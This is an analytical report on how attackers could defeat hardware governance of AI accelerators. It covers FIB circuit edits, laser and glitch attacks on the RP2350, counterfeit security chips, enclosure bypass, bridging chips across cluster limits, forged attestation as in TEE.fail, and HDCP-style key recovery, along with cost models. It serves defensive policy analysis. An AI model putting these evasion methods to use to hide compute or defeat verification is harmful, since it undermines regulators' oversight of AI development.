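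Muench described the work as a "multi-month project" with many dead ends. Users could block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by changing the chip's settings, but Raspberry Pi had no remedy for Cullen's or Courdesses's on chips it had already sold. Those two attacks also require physical changes to the chip, which *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes as irreversible and potentially destructive. Repeating an attack takes effort even when its details are published. Bits and Bytes Security's *Reproducing the RP2350 OTP Power Glitch Attack* (2026) recounts the difficulties its author had in copying Cullen's attack.

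IOActive's attack on antifuse memory took longer to develop than it takes to repeat. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) report in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that they needed two test chips and about three days in the laboratory to work out how the memory was arranged. Each target then took a day of preparation and a few hours on the focused ion beam (FIB). A university laboratory charges around $200 an hour for the instrument, or about $400 with a trained operator, so four hours with an operator would cost roughly $1,600. An older method, which examined the bits almost one at a time, would have cost more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key.

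The new method read the bits in pairs and couldn't tell which of the two was set. It would still recover a whole key if the neighbouring bits were blank, which Zonenberg and colleagues thought likely in many products. Zonenberg (2025), in *Extracting Antifuse Secrets from the DEF CON 32 badge (RP2350)*, also considers it highly likely that every product with the same family of memory as the RP2350, made on the same 40-nanometre process, is vulnerable.

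But the attack destroys the chip. IOActive polished away the chip's upper wiring to reach the antifuses, and anyone who did this to an accelerator would get its key but could no longer use the accelerator. Anderson considers destructive reading of limited interest when every device has a different key, and Zonenberg and colleagues recommend per-device keys as a defence.

Raspberry Pi later released a hardened version of the chip, the A4. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) defeated it with a laser. To find the circuit that controls the debugging port, Plin photographed the faint light that transistors give off when they switch, and compared the light as the chip switched different bits on and off. Each of the five comparisons took about 11 hours, and together they narrowed the main laser scan to 0.006 per cent of the chip's logic area. Once Plin had found the right two spots, the laser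 could reopen the port in as little as five seconds.

The attack equipment cost about $250,000. Plin tested only one chip, had to expose its back, and lost access whenever the processor fully restarted. A second chip would need the same preparation and probably some recalibration, but the attacker could skip most of the 55 hours of imaging.

These results are weak evidence about accelerators. An RP2350 costs about a dollar, so researchers can afford to destroy many of them. Its circuit features are much larger than an H100's, and Raspberry Pi publishes detailed documentation. Plin could also run test programs that switched the relevant circuit on demand, which an accelerator's owner could not easily do if the security processor accepted only the manufacturer's firmware.

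However, a few individuals and small teams broke the RP2350 for prizes of $20,000, and a state could spend thousands of times as much. Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked and how expensive and complex laser attacks would be. The results probably apply more directly to the companion security device on the H100's board, which is a small microcontroller like the RP2350, than to the GPU.

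### Microprobing and circuit editing

In microprobing, an attacker places fine needles on the wires inside a running chip and records the signals, which may include a key on its way from memory to the processor. Anderson notes that a physically unclonable function doesn't prevent this, since the chip has to read the key to use it. Laboratories can buy probing stations second-hand, but a modern chip has so many layers of wiring that the attacker usually needs a focused ion beam (FIB) to dig down to the right wire and deposit a metal contact. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) called this "quite a challenging task" even on an old chip with 250-nanometre features. It added that universities rented out FIBs from $50, but that using one took a lot of training.

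Some chips have a mesh of sensor wires on top and erase their keys if anyone breaks it. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) explains that a skilled focused ion beam (FIB) operator can dig between the wires or add a bypass that keeps the alarm circuit intact. It lists one instrument's precision as 5 nanometres. The operator must repeat this work on every chip and may destroy some of them.

Circuit editing uses the same instrument to cut wires inside a chip or add new ones. Akerson (2023), in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, calls it a well-established way to repair defects directly, and chipmakers use it to test corrections before paying for a new version of a design. For someone who wants to use an accelerator, editing has the advantage over other invasive attacks that, if it disconnects the licence check, the change is permanent and the chip needs no further work.

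But chipmakers have the design files and need only a few working samples. An attacker must find the right wires without those files, then repeat each cut on every accelerator. EAG (2020), a laboratory company that offers circuit editing, warns that the tools are not fully automated and that success depends critically on the operator's experience, for example in recognising when the beam has cut through the right layer.

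### Can a FIB edit an advanced chip?

Petrie argues that editing accelerators on a large scale would be extremely complex. Chips made on processes below 7 nanometres have features too small for the most common focused ion beam (FIB) tools, which use gallium ions. Attackers would also need to make thousands of precise edits to each chip to disable all its security blocks. Designers could put the security transistors right beside transistors the chip needs for computing, so that a slightly misplaced cut would damage the chip.

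Jonathan_H, who posts on the LessWrong forum for TamperSec, disagrees. He or she says that gallium beams can edit features of about 7 nanometres, that helium beams can edit features of 1 to 2 nanometres at three to five times the price, and that attackers can also go in through the back of the chip, where little wiring is in the way. Jonathan_H estimates that one edit would probably cost less than $1,000, including up to an hour on an instrument that rents for $100 to $350 an hour and about a day of preparation. TamperSec sells enclosures meant to prevent such edits, so it has a commercial interest in the question. The estimate was also provisional, as Jonathan_H was mentoring a project to calculate more accurate figures.

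Jonathan_H made one factual mistake in saying that the H100 comes from TSMC's "3nm" process. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes it with a process called 4N, from its 5-nanometre family. The correction slightly helps Jonathan_H's argument, because the H100's features are a little larger than those of a 3-nanometre chip.

The names of these processes are brand names and don't give the size of a wire. On a 5-nanometre process, the finest wires repeat about every 28 nanometres, so each is around 14 nanometres wide. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that neon beams have cut trenches as narrow as 14 nanometres, with no more surrounding damage than gallium beams cause. A good operator could therefore probably cut one of these wires, though with almost no room for error. Adding a wire is less precise, to within a few tens of nanometres according to *Tamper Resistance*.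 An attacker might avoid needing such precision by finding a wider wire that serves the same purpose.

Engineers already work on chips at this scale. *PFIB Delayering– Nanoprobing Workflow on 5nm FinFET device* (2022), a conference paper, covers probing individual transistors on a 5-nanometre chip and how the ion beam changes them. Another conference paper, *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022), tests how edits through the back of a chip affect its components. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *FIB circuit edit using the Centrios HX Advanced Circuit Edit System* advertises an instrument for the most advanced chips, including those with a newer generation of transistors than the H100's. Small features alone therefore seem unlikely to stop a state. It is much less clear how often an outsider without the design files would succeed, or whether an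 edited accelerator would run reliably for months.

The $1,000 estimate is probably too low for an H100. It includes one day of preparation, a figure taken from IOActive's work on the RP2350, which left no working chip. Someone editing an accelerator would have to thin the silicon without damaging the transistors or the stacks of memory in the same package, then refit a cooler that can remove 700 watts. If one attempt in ten ruined a $30,000 accelerator, the losses alone would average $3,000 per attempt.

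The number of edits matters even more than their size. If a mechanism depends on a single check, one edit might be enough. If it requires 1,000 edits at five minutes each, the work would take three and a half days of instrument time, which alone would cost between about $8,000 and $29,000 per chip at Jonathan_H's hourly rates. At an hour per edit, instrument time would cost at least $100,000, more than the accelerator is worth.

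Future chips may be harder to attack from the back. A paper at the VLSI Symposium (2026), a chip technology conference, describes TSMC's A16 process for AI and other high-performance chips, which delivers power through metal on the back of the chip. That metal would obstruct both ion beams and lasers. Jonathan_H acknowledged that this change was coming, but it does not protect accelerators already sold.

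### Replacing a security component on the board

Jonathan_H suggests that replacing the H100's companion security device with a counterfeit would be simpler than editing the GPU. An attacker would first have to work out how the two chips communicate and program an imitation that approves any firmware. After that, each board needs one cheap part and perhaps an hour from a technician who can solder fine components. Heat from the soldering might damage a few boards. If the attack works, it is probably the cheapest of the invasive attacks to repeat.

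Whether a counterfeit companion chip works depends on what the GPU checks for itself. If the GPU's own boot ROM verifies the firmware's signature, the counterfeit cannot make it accept altered firmware. If the GPU and its companion authenticate each other with a secret unique to that pair, the attacker must first extract the secret from the original companion on every board. A well-equipped laboratory may be able to extract secrets even from a specialised security chip. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux used laser faults to attack the protected memory of one such chip, which manufacturers widely use for secure boot.

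One precedent is the modchip, a small circuit that games console owners add to the board to get around the manufacturer's restrictions. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) complain in *SoK* that research on protecting circuit boards often cites modchips but rarely discusses security architecture, meaning which component trusts which, and this is the main question for the H100's companion device.

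### Opening a tamper-responsive enclosure

A tamper-responsive enclosure surrounds the hardware with sensors, and erases the keys or disables the chip when the sensors detect a break-in. *Tamper Resistance* describes several ways to get past these sensors. With some early security modules, a maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Other designs embedded fine wires in hard epoxy, which an attacker could slowly wear away with a sandblaster before bridging the wires. In 2018 the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov used acid to expose a chip that was still running inside a device with this kind of protection.

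Attackers have also used cold, because memory chips that are cold enough keep their contents for seconds or minutes after losing power. A thief could freeze a module, cut it open and read the keys before they faded. Better modules have temperature alarms, but an alarm that is too sensitive can disable a module that nobody is attacking. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that arrived dead, possibly because aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C.

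The IBM 4758, whose hardware Anderson's group never broke, had four overlapping zigzag conductors inside a plastic sheet. IBM set the sheet in a chemically similar material, so an attacker cutting inwards would have trouble finding the conductors.

An attacker would learn to open an enclosure on practice units and could expect to lose several. Knowing where the sensors run makes later units easier, but each one still needs the same slow cutting, and a slip at any point may permanently disable the accelerator. Once inside, the attacker still has to probe, edit or replace something to defeat the governance mechanism, so the enclosure adds labour and losses to the attack on every chip. A sensor blind spot shared by every unit would remove much of that added labour and loss.

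## When does breaking one chip free many others?

One-for-many attacks work because a broken chip can sometimes do something for intact chips, such as responding to a regulator's queries in their place or passing data between them. These attacks fit neither of the two main types, class breaks and per-device attacks.

To compare mechanisms, let *N* be the number of chips an attacker wants to use and *k* the smallest number they must break to do so. The attack then costs about *F* + *mk*, where *F* is again the fixed cost and *m* is the cost per broken chip. In a per-device attack, *k* is close to *N* and *m* is substantial. A class break makes *m* small, whereas a one-for-many attack makes *k* small. If breaking each chip costs $5,000, an attacker who wants to use 20,000 chips pays $100 million before fixed costs when *k* is 20,000, but $1 million when *k* is 200.

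The number of devices an attacker must compromise, *k*, depends on the attacker's goal. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that one compromised device might be enough to steal sensitive data, while getting around licensing might require modifying thousands or even millions of accelerators.

A small *k* also makes destructive attacks useful. If one key can serve 20,000 chips, the attacker loses little by ruining the chip it came from, for example by reading the key with a focused ion beam.

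The table gives *k* for each mechanism, assuming that the attacker has no class break.

| Mechanism | What a broken chip can do for intact ones | Chips to break (*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licences, each tied to one chip | Nothing, since every chip checks its own licence | Near *N* |
| Location checks that match each device key to a sales record | Nothing, since each key answers for one chip | Near *N* |
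| Location checks that accept any genuine key | Its key can answer for all of them | 1, or even 0 |
| Connection limits | Carry data between supposedly separate clusters | A few per cluster |
| Attestation, if the verifier counts and cross-checks claims | Very little | Near *N* |
| Attestation, if the verifier does neither | Its key can sign false reports about any of them | As low as 1 |

### Licences and location checks

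Licences have a high *k* because each chip runs its own check and accepts only licences that carry its device ID. An attacker who disables the check on one chip can run that chip without a licence, but other chips still need one. Rewriting the IDs so that all the chips could share a licence would also require altering every chip.

*k* might fall below *N* mainly because several chips may share their physical protection. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a separate processor that checks how an accelerator is used, and sealing both inside an enclosure. It could surround a single chip, a tray, a rack or even a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design and deploy, but an attacker who opens one gets access to everything inside it. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, so 20,000 accelerators would fill 278 racks. If one processor enforced the rules for each rack, the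 attacker would have to defeat 278 processors. If each accelerator had its own, the attacker would still have to defeat 20,000 processors after opening the racks.

For location checks, *k* depends on the regulator's records. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 20,000 accelerators and secretly ships them to China. If the regulator has a list of the chips sold there and expects an answer from each, the smuggler must extract 20,000 device keys without damaging the chips. The smuggler could then load the keys onto equipment in Malaysia, which would answer the challenges. The extraction would be expensive even if that equipment were cheap.

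A regulator with incomplete sales records, or one trying to protect owners' privacy, might instead accept an answer from any genuine chip. The smuggler would then need only one key, and might not have to extract it, since one intact chip left in Malaysia could answer every challenge.

These values of *k* apply to a smuggler who wants to avoid suspicion. A location check alone doesn't disable a chip, unless the regulator combines it with a mechanism that can, such as an operating licence. Without one, a state that doesn't mind discovery could ignore the challenges and wouldn't need to break any chips.

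An owner may also be able to mislead the regulator about distance without touching the chips. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so a regulator might estimate distance from typical speeds rather than the speed of light. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could then rent a private fibre line to make the chips look closer than they are. Suppose the regulator assumes that signals average half the speed of light. A chip 1,200 kilometres away, on a direct fibre that carries signals at two-thirds of the speed of light, would reply after 12 milliseconds and appear only 900 kilometres away. A single line could make all the chips in a data centre look closer in this way.

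The servers that send the challenges are another shared target. Someone who tampered with a server's clock, or with the figures it uses to convert time into distance, could falsify the location of every chip it measures. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using many well-protected servers and taking repeated measurements, which would make both attacks harder. If the regulator used only the speed of light to convert time into distance, the private line would not help the owner, but the regulator would know each chip's location less precisely.

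### Bridges between clusters

Connection limits are the clearest case in which a few broken chips can free many others. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a few compromised devices could bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate, which might make this limit much easier to defeat than a mechanism the attacker must break on every chip.

The attack relies on data parallelism, a standard way to divide up training. Each cluster holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different examples. After each step, the clusters average their gradients, the adjustments to the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) that each cluster computed from its examples. Every cluster then applies the same averaged adjustment to its copy before the next step.

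Most of the communication in this process stays inside a cluster. The chips in each cluster first combine their gradients into one average, using connections the limit allows, and only that average has to leave. A broken chip can send it to a broken chip in the next cluster. The intact chips exchange data only with permitted partners, which include the broken chip in their own cluster.

The number of bridges needed depends on the size of the model and the speed of the links. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 16,000 H100s. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is 810 gigabytes. A fast network card can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, so a single bridge would need about eight seconds to send the cluster's average and another eight to bring back the combined result. Eight bridges would reduce the total to about two seconds.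 That would probably be tolerable if each training step took several seconds, particularly if the chips could keep computing during part of the exchange.

If each cluster needs eight bridges, the fraction of chips the attacker must break is eight divided by the number of chips in a cluster. For 20,000 accelerators, that is 160 chips (0.8 per cent) in clusters of 1,000, or 1,600 chips (8 per cent) in clusters of 100. Smaller clusters therefore raise *k*. If a cluster had too little memory to train the whole model, the attacker would also have to split the model between clusters, which normally involves exchanging much more data and so would require more bridges. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3 would need clusters of at least 81 H100s with 80 gigabytes each to avoid being split.

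Bridges are also hard to find by inspection. If only 0.8 per cent of the chips show signs of tampering, an inspector who examines thirty at random has about a 21 per cent chance of finding one, and would have to examine around 370 to have a 95 per cent chance.

Encrypting the links between chips makes it harder to add an unauthorised device, but a broken authorised device can still put others at risk. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne outline, each device encrypts everything it sends with one temporary key, which it shares with every intended recipient. This suits AI training, where a chip often sends the same data to many others. But a broken device holds the temporary keys of all the devices that send to it, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker could use these keys to read or forge those devices' messages. The risk of forgery would be lower if each sender occasionally signed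 its messages with its private key.

An owner may also be able to join clusters without breaking any chips, by sending data through the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be slower than a direct connection, and suggest designers could add more delay to discourage it. The bridge attack matters most when the limit otherwise makes these slower routes impractical.

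### One key, many false reports

If an attestation verifier checks only that a signature is genuine, an attacker who steals one chip's device key can sign false claims about that chip and others.

Suppose an owner has 1,000 AI chips and uses 999 of them for a secret training run. Those 999 chips are intact and would report the run truthfully, so the owner withholds their reports and sends 999 false ones signed with a key extracted from the remaining chip. A verifier with a list of all 1,000 chips would notice that 999 hadn't reported and that one had reported 1,000 times. The verifier could also compare the reports with the site's electricity use. To deceive this verifier, the owner would have to extract nearly every chip's key and make the false reports consistent with the other evidence.

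Researchers have demonstrated the weaker case on commercial hardware. TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October 2025, is an attack on the trusted execution environments in server processors. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they placed a device between a server's memory and its socket, and worked out secret keys from patterns in the encrypted traffic. They say they built the equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a similar set-up at about $170,000.

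The team attacked fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processors and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel (2025) also listed its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. It said its protection was not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position, according to Chuang and colleagues.

On the Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel-certified key that the processor uses to prove its identity. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's checks classed it as trusted. With the key, the researchers approved their own attestation keys, which they could use to sign false reports on any processor. A verifier would see a valid chain of signatures leading back to Intel, even if the computer described in the report had no protected environment.

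Chuang and colleagues then used the false Intel reports to get past Nvidia's attestation. When a program runs on a protected GPU, the verifier normally requires evidence about both the GPU and the computer that controls it. The researchers presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. This let them run two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without protection while still passing Nvidia's check.

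The attack worked without a key from an Nvidia GPU because the verifier had no reliable evidence that the GPU in one report was attached to the computer in the other. A draft on the website of the IETF, an internet standards body, addresses this gap for Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It describes how a verifier can confirm that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs are cryptographically bound together.

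An owner of governed accelerators might use the same weakness to hide a large training run. One GPU would do permitted work and produce genuine reports, which the owner would present as evidence about many others. Asking for a fresh report each time wouldn't prevent this, because the owner could pass each request to the same GPU. The verifier would have to check which GPU had answered and whether it had already reported for another machine.

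Many of the systems that TEE.fail affected belonged to blockchain networks that, by design, let anyone join with a valid attestation, wherever the computer was. Bellemare (2024) had already warned in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that this approach assumes nobody with physical access can extract a processor's root secret cheaply or easily. Several networks have since begun to check where a processor is or to admit only approved ones. If a network approves processors individually, a key extracted from an unapproved one no longer works there.

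TEE.fail showed that one extracted key was enough to support false claims about other machines. It is not evidence that an accelerator's own key is equally easy to extract. The H100's main memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't simply put a device between them.

False reports can also undermine other mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew operating licences only after receiving evidence that the owner had followed the rules. An owner who can forge that evidence receives genuine licences and doesn't need to break the licence check. For an owner who still deals with the regulator, a licence that depends on attestation is therefore no harder to get around than the attestation. Forging evidence wouldn't help a state with smuggled chips if the regulator refused to license those chips.

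Petrie and Aarne's method of counting the operations behind an AI model has a related weakness. Each device keeps a log of how many operations every contributing accelerator has performed, and sends the log along with its data. The next device adds the entries to its own log. This catches an owner who presents one large training run as several small ones. But a broken device could receive the results of a large run and send them on with most of the log missing, and the intact devices further along would report a total that was far too low. If each accelerator signed its own entry, an attacker couldn't alter the numbers but could still leave entries out.

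### How 40 HDCP keys revealed all the others

In the attacks described so far, a stolen key is useful because a verifier accepts it for the wrong chip. If the keys are mathematically related, an attacker may be able to calculate the correct key for a chip they have never touched. HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), Intel's system for encrypting video between a player and a screen, had this flaw. Every device had a different private key, but in 2001 *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, showed that 40 suitable keys were enough to calculate the rest.

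Each HDCP device has a public key, *v*, which is a list of 20 ones and 20 zeros in some order. It also has a private key, *u*, which is a list of 40 large numbers. When two devices connect, they exchange public keys. Each device looks at where the ones are in the other's public key, takes its own private numbers from those positions and adds them up. The two totals are the same, and the devices use this total as their shared secret. (They keep only the last 56 binary digits of each number, which is called working modulo 2^56.)

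The totals match because a central authority calculates all the private keys from one secret table of numbers, the master matrix *S*, which has 40 rows and 40 columns. In the simplest version, *S* is symmetric, meaning that its rows are the same as its columns, and each private key is

*u* = *Sv*

For example, suppose *S* has only two rows, (3, 5) and (5, 2). This simplified example omits the rule that half the digits in a public key must be ones.

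| Device | Public key *v* | Private key *u* = *Sv* |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (3, 5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (5, 2) |
| C | (1, 1) | (8, 7) |

When A and B connect, A takes its second private number because the 1 in B's public key is in second place. B takes its first by the same rule, and both get 5. An eavesdropper who knows only the public keys can't calculate this number.

But someone who has broken A and B has both columns of the master matrix. They can also see that C's public key is the sum of A's and B's public keys. C's private key must therefore be the sum of A's and B's private keys, so they can calculate it without touching C: (3, 5) + (5, 2) = (8, 7).

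The full matrix contains 1,600 unknown numbers. Each broken device supplies 40 equations, one for each number in its private key, so 40 devices supply 1,600. Crosby and colleagues calculated that an ordinary desktop computer could solve them in a few seconds.

The 40 public keys must be independent, because a key that an attacker could have calculated from the others adds no information. The exact condition, given the modular arithmetic, is that combinations of the 40 keys must produce every possible public key. Crosby and colleagues tested 10,000 random sets of each size to see how often they contained 40 suitable keys:

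| Devices in the set | Chance of finding 40 suitable keys |
|---|---|
| 40 | 29.5% |
| 42 | 77.3% |
| 44 | 94.0% |
| 46 | 98.2% |
| 50 | 99.9% |

An attacker could avoid this small uncertainty because HDCP devices give out their public keys freely. The attacker could collect public keys first, find a suitable set of 40, and only then extract the private keys from those devices. Forty devices' private keys were enough however many HDCP devices existed.

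The attacker could also get keys without breaking any devices, because manufacturers could buy 10,000 pairs from the authority for $16,000. That is $1.60 a pair, or $64 for 40 pairs. Crosby and colleagues concluded that the authority was in effect selling a large part of its master secret to every manufacturer.

Anyone with the matrix could decrypt the traffic between any two devices or impersonate either of them. HDCP had a blacklist for stolen keys, but an attacker could make new keys that weren't on it. In the simplest version of the system, a fake screen could even send the player's own public key back to it and calculate the matching private key on the spot, because the player didn't check whether the two keys were the same. If the authority had signed each public key, attackers couldn't have invented new ones, but they could still have copied existing devices and decrypted their traffic.

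The authority kept its method of generating keys secret, but Crosby and colleagues proved that any method would have the same weakness if it let the devices reach matching totals in the way HDCP required. The designers had avoided standard public-key cryptography because they wanted a circuit with fewer than 10,000 logic gates. Their scheme closely resembled one Rolf Blom published in the 1980s. Blom had recognised that users could break his scheme by combining their keys, and had tried to make the number of users required as large as possible.

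On 14 September 2010, news broke that somebody had posted the master key online. Two days later, Intel confirmed that the key was genuine and said it was investigating how it had leaked, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. The leak therefore doesn't prove that anybody had extracted 40 device keys. It did confirm how much depended on the matrix, since an Intel spokesperson said the company could use the leaked key to make valid device keys, TechSpot reported. Intel expected copyright law to deter people from selling devices that exploited the leak, but copyright law wouldn't deter a state.

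KeeLoq receivers contained the manufacturer key, but no HDCP player or screen contained the whole master matrix. A designer who checked only that every HDCP device had a different key would have found nothing wrong.

A similar scheme could appeal to designers of connection limits for accelerators. If every pair among 100,000 chips needs its own shared secret, there are about 5 billion secrets. A master matrix would let the chips calculate these when needed, without storing them all or contacting a server. Standard public-key cryptography can do the same job without giving the chips related private keys, and an H100 has ample room for the circuits.

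Device keys must be independent as well as different, so that knowing any number of them doesn't help an attacker calculate another. Suppose a state had 20,000 accelerators whose keys were related in the same way as HDCP's. It could destroy 50 of them to read their keys, losing $1.5 million if each was worth $30,000, and then calculate the keys of the other 19,950. It could answer location checks and sign attestations for all of those chips, even if the regulator had a complete sales record and checked every key against it.

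## How does the difference change the cost of unlocking tens of thousands of accelerators?

An attacker who can choose between a class break and a per-device attack will pay for whichever is cheaper. Let *F_c* be the fixed cost of the class break, *F_p* the fixed cost of the per-device attack, and *c* what the per-device attack costs for each chip unlocked. If *k* is again the number of chips the attacker must break, the attacker pays the smaller of these two amounts:

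*F_c* or *F_p* + *kc*

An attacker will choose the cheaper method, so a manufacturer can spend a great deal on protection that makes no difference. Suppose a class break costs $100 million and a per-device attack on 50,000 chips costs $438 million. If a better enclosure raises the cost of the per-device attack to $2 billion, the attacker still pays $100 million for the class break. The enclosure helps only if the manufacturer also makes class breaks harder to find. Likewise, flawless firmware adds little protection if a laboratory can unlock each chip cheaply.

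### The cost of one unlocked chip

The work on each chip is only part of *c*, because some chips don't survive it. Let *m* be the cost of the work, *p* the price of a replacement chip, and *y* the survival rate, meaning the share of treated chips that end up unlocked and working. To get one unlocked chip, the attacker has to buy and treat 1/*y* chips on average, which costs (*m* + *p*)/*y*. A working chip would have cost *p* even without a lock. The extra cost is therefore

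*c* = (*m* + *p*)/*y* − *p* = (*m* + (1 − *y*)*p*)/*y*

For illustration, take *m* as $1,000, which is a low estimate for a single edit with a focused ion beam, *p* as $30,000 and *y* as 0.8. The survival rate is a guess. These figures give

*c* = ($1,000 + 0.2 × $30,000)/0.8 = $8,750

An attacker who wants 50,000 unlocked chips would have to treat 62,500 and would ruin 12,500 of them. The work would cost $62.5 million and the ruined chips $375 million, which is 86 per cent of the total of about $438 million. If every chip survived, the total would be only $50 million, or about 3 per cent of the chips' $1.5 billion purchase price.

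The survival rate should also count chips that work at first but fail later as losses. If a tenth of the unlocked chips in this example failed soon after going into use, *y* would drop to 0.72 and the total would rise to about $650 million. A failed attempt that leaves the chip intact adds only the cost of another attempt, which belongs in *m*.

Technicians would also improve with practice, so a large campaign could have a higher survival rate than early trials. If 30 per cent of the first 1,000 chips survived and 95 per cent of the rest did, the attacker would get 50,000 unlocked chips by treating about 53,300, at a total cost of about $153 million.

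### When a class break is cheaper

The two attacks cost the same when the number of chips is

*k* = (*F_c* − *F_p*)/*c*

The class break is cheaper above this number of chips. If *F_c* is $100 million and *F_p* is small enough to ignore, the break-even point is about 11,400 chips when *c* is $8,750. It rises to 100,000 chips when every chip survives and *c* is $1,000. If developing the per-device attack costs $20 million, the break-even points fall to about 9,100 and 80,000 chips.

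A smuggler with 2,400 chips, like the one who used a shell company in Malaysia, would pay about $21 million to unlock them one by one at $8,750 each, so would have no reason to spend $100 million on a class break. A state with 50,000 chips would prefer the class break if unlocking them individually destroyed a fifth of them, but not if nearly all still worked afterward.

This comparison assumes that the search for a class break succeeds. An attacker who spends $100 million and finds nothing must still pay for the per-device attack. If attacking the devices one by one would cost $438 million in total, searching first saves money on average only if the chance of success is above 23 per cent. If it would cost $50 million, a $100 million search isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed.

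A state might also expect to reuse a class break on later purchases of the same model, until the manufacturer corrected the flaw in new production. A per-device attack would cost the same again for each new batch. A state that planned to buy 50,000 chips a year for three years should therefore compare the cost of the class break with the cost of unlocking 150,000 chips individually.

### What accelerators cost in 2026

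The $30,000 in the example is close to the asking price of a used H100. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives median asking prices for eight-accelerator servers. Per accelerator, the medians are $30,750 for a refurbished H100 server, $40,555 for a new one, and $68,035 for a new server with B300s, a more recent Nvidia model. Asking prices for new B300 servers range from about $50,000 to $85,000 per accelerator.

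These prices include the rest of the server. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that Nvidia itself receives $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025 for an H100 or the similar H200, and $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia combines with its own general-purpose processors. An attacker who could replace ruined chips one at a time would pay roughly Nvidia's per-chip price, while one who had to buy whole servers from smugglers would pay more.

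Buyers in China pay much more than buyers in the United States, and Chinese prices rose quickly during 2026. A B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and about 7 million yuan ($1 million) by April 2026, compared with $550,000 in the United States, according to Benzinga, relaying Reuters. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that a crackdown on smuggling had cut off supply while Chinese technology companies wanted more computing power. By 10 October, sellers in Shenzhen were asking over 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million), according to *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing.

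In November the asking price reached $3 million to $3.4 million, according to Washington Post figures cited by Shalev (2026) in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*. That is $375,000 to $425,000 per accelerator. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, put the markup at five to six times the US price.

Perhaps few buyers pay that much. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300 servers in Shenzhen without completing a deal, and described a market full of fraud and goods that did not exist. The prices also come from a small market and could change a lot if somebody tried to buy or sell 50,000 accelerators.

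### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves out the fixed cost of developing the attack.

| Change to the example | Extra cost per unlocked chip | Total for 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| No change (*m* = $1,000, *p* = $30,000, *y* = 0.8) | $8,750 | $438 million |
| Work costs $500 | $8,125 | $406 million |
| Work costs $5,000 | $13,750 | $688 million |
| Work costs $10,000 | $20,000 | $1 billion |
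| Replacement chip costs $25,000 | $7,500 | $375 million |
| Replacement chip costs $68,000 | $18,250 | $913 million |
| Replacement chip costs $400,000 | $101,250 | $5.1 billion |
| 50 per cent of chips survive | $32,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 90 per cent survive | $4,444 | $222 million |
| 99 per cent survive | $1,313 | $66 million |

As long as the work is cheap, the survival rate matters more than the cost of the work. Halving the share of chips destroyed, from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, saves almost half, while halving the cost of the work saves only 7 per cent. In the original example, raising the survival rate by one percentage point is worth about $390 per chip treated. The attacker should therefore accept slower, more careful work if it saves even a few more chips.

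A manufacturer can use the same arithmetic to compare defenses. In the original example, doubling the cost of the work adds only $62.5 million to the attacker's total, while making the attack destroy half the chips adds more than $1 billion. The work costs more than the expected hardware loss only when it exceeds $6,000 per chip treated. An attack that requires hundreds of edits to each chip could easily exceed that amount.

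A higher chip price makes the attack more expensive in dollars but hardly changes its cost as a share of the chip's price. The lock adds 29 per cent to the price of a $30,000 accelerator, 27 per cent at $68,000 and 25 per cent at $400,000. At high prices, this percentage depends almost entirely on the survival rate.

The cost of unlocking chips individually rises in proportion to their number. At $8,750 each, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $87.5 million and unlocking 100,000 costs $875 million. A one-for-many attack that joined 50,000 accelerators into one training cluster by breaking 8% of them would cost $35 million, well below a $100 million class break.

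### What 50,000 accelerators amount to

Fifty thousand accelerators would have been a large cluster in 2024. In September of that year, the largest AI data centre, Colossus 1, had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. The record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, which projected that Colossus 2 in Tennessee would pass the computing power of a million H100s in July 2026. Fifty thousand H100s would provide less than 5 per cent of the computing power of a site that size, and fifty thousand B300s would provide about 11 per cent, since each B300 has the computing power of roughly two and a half H100s.

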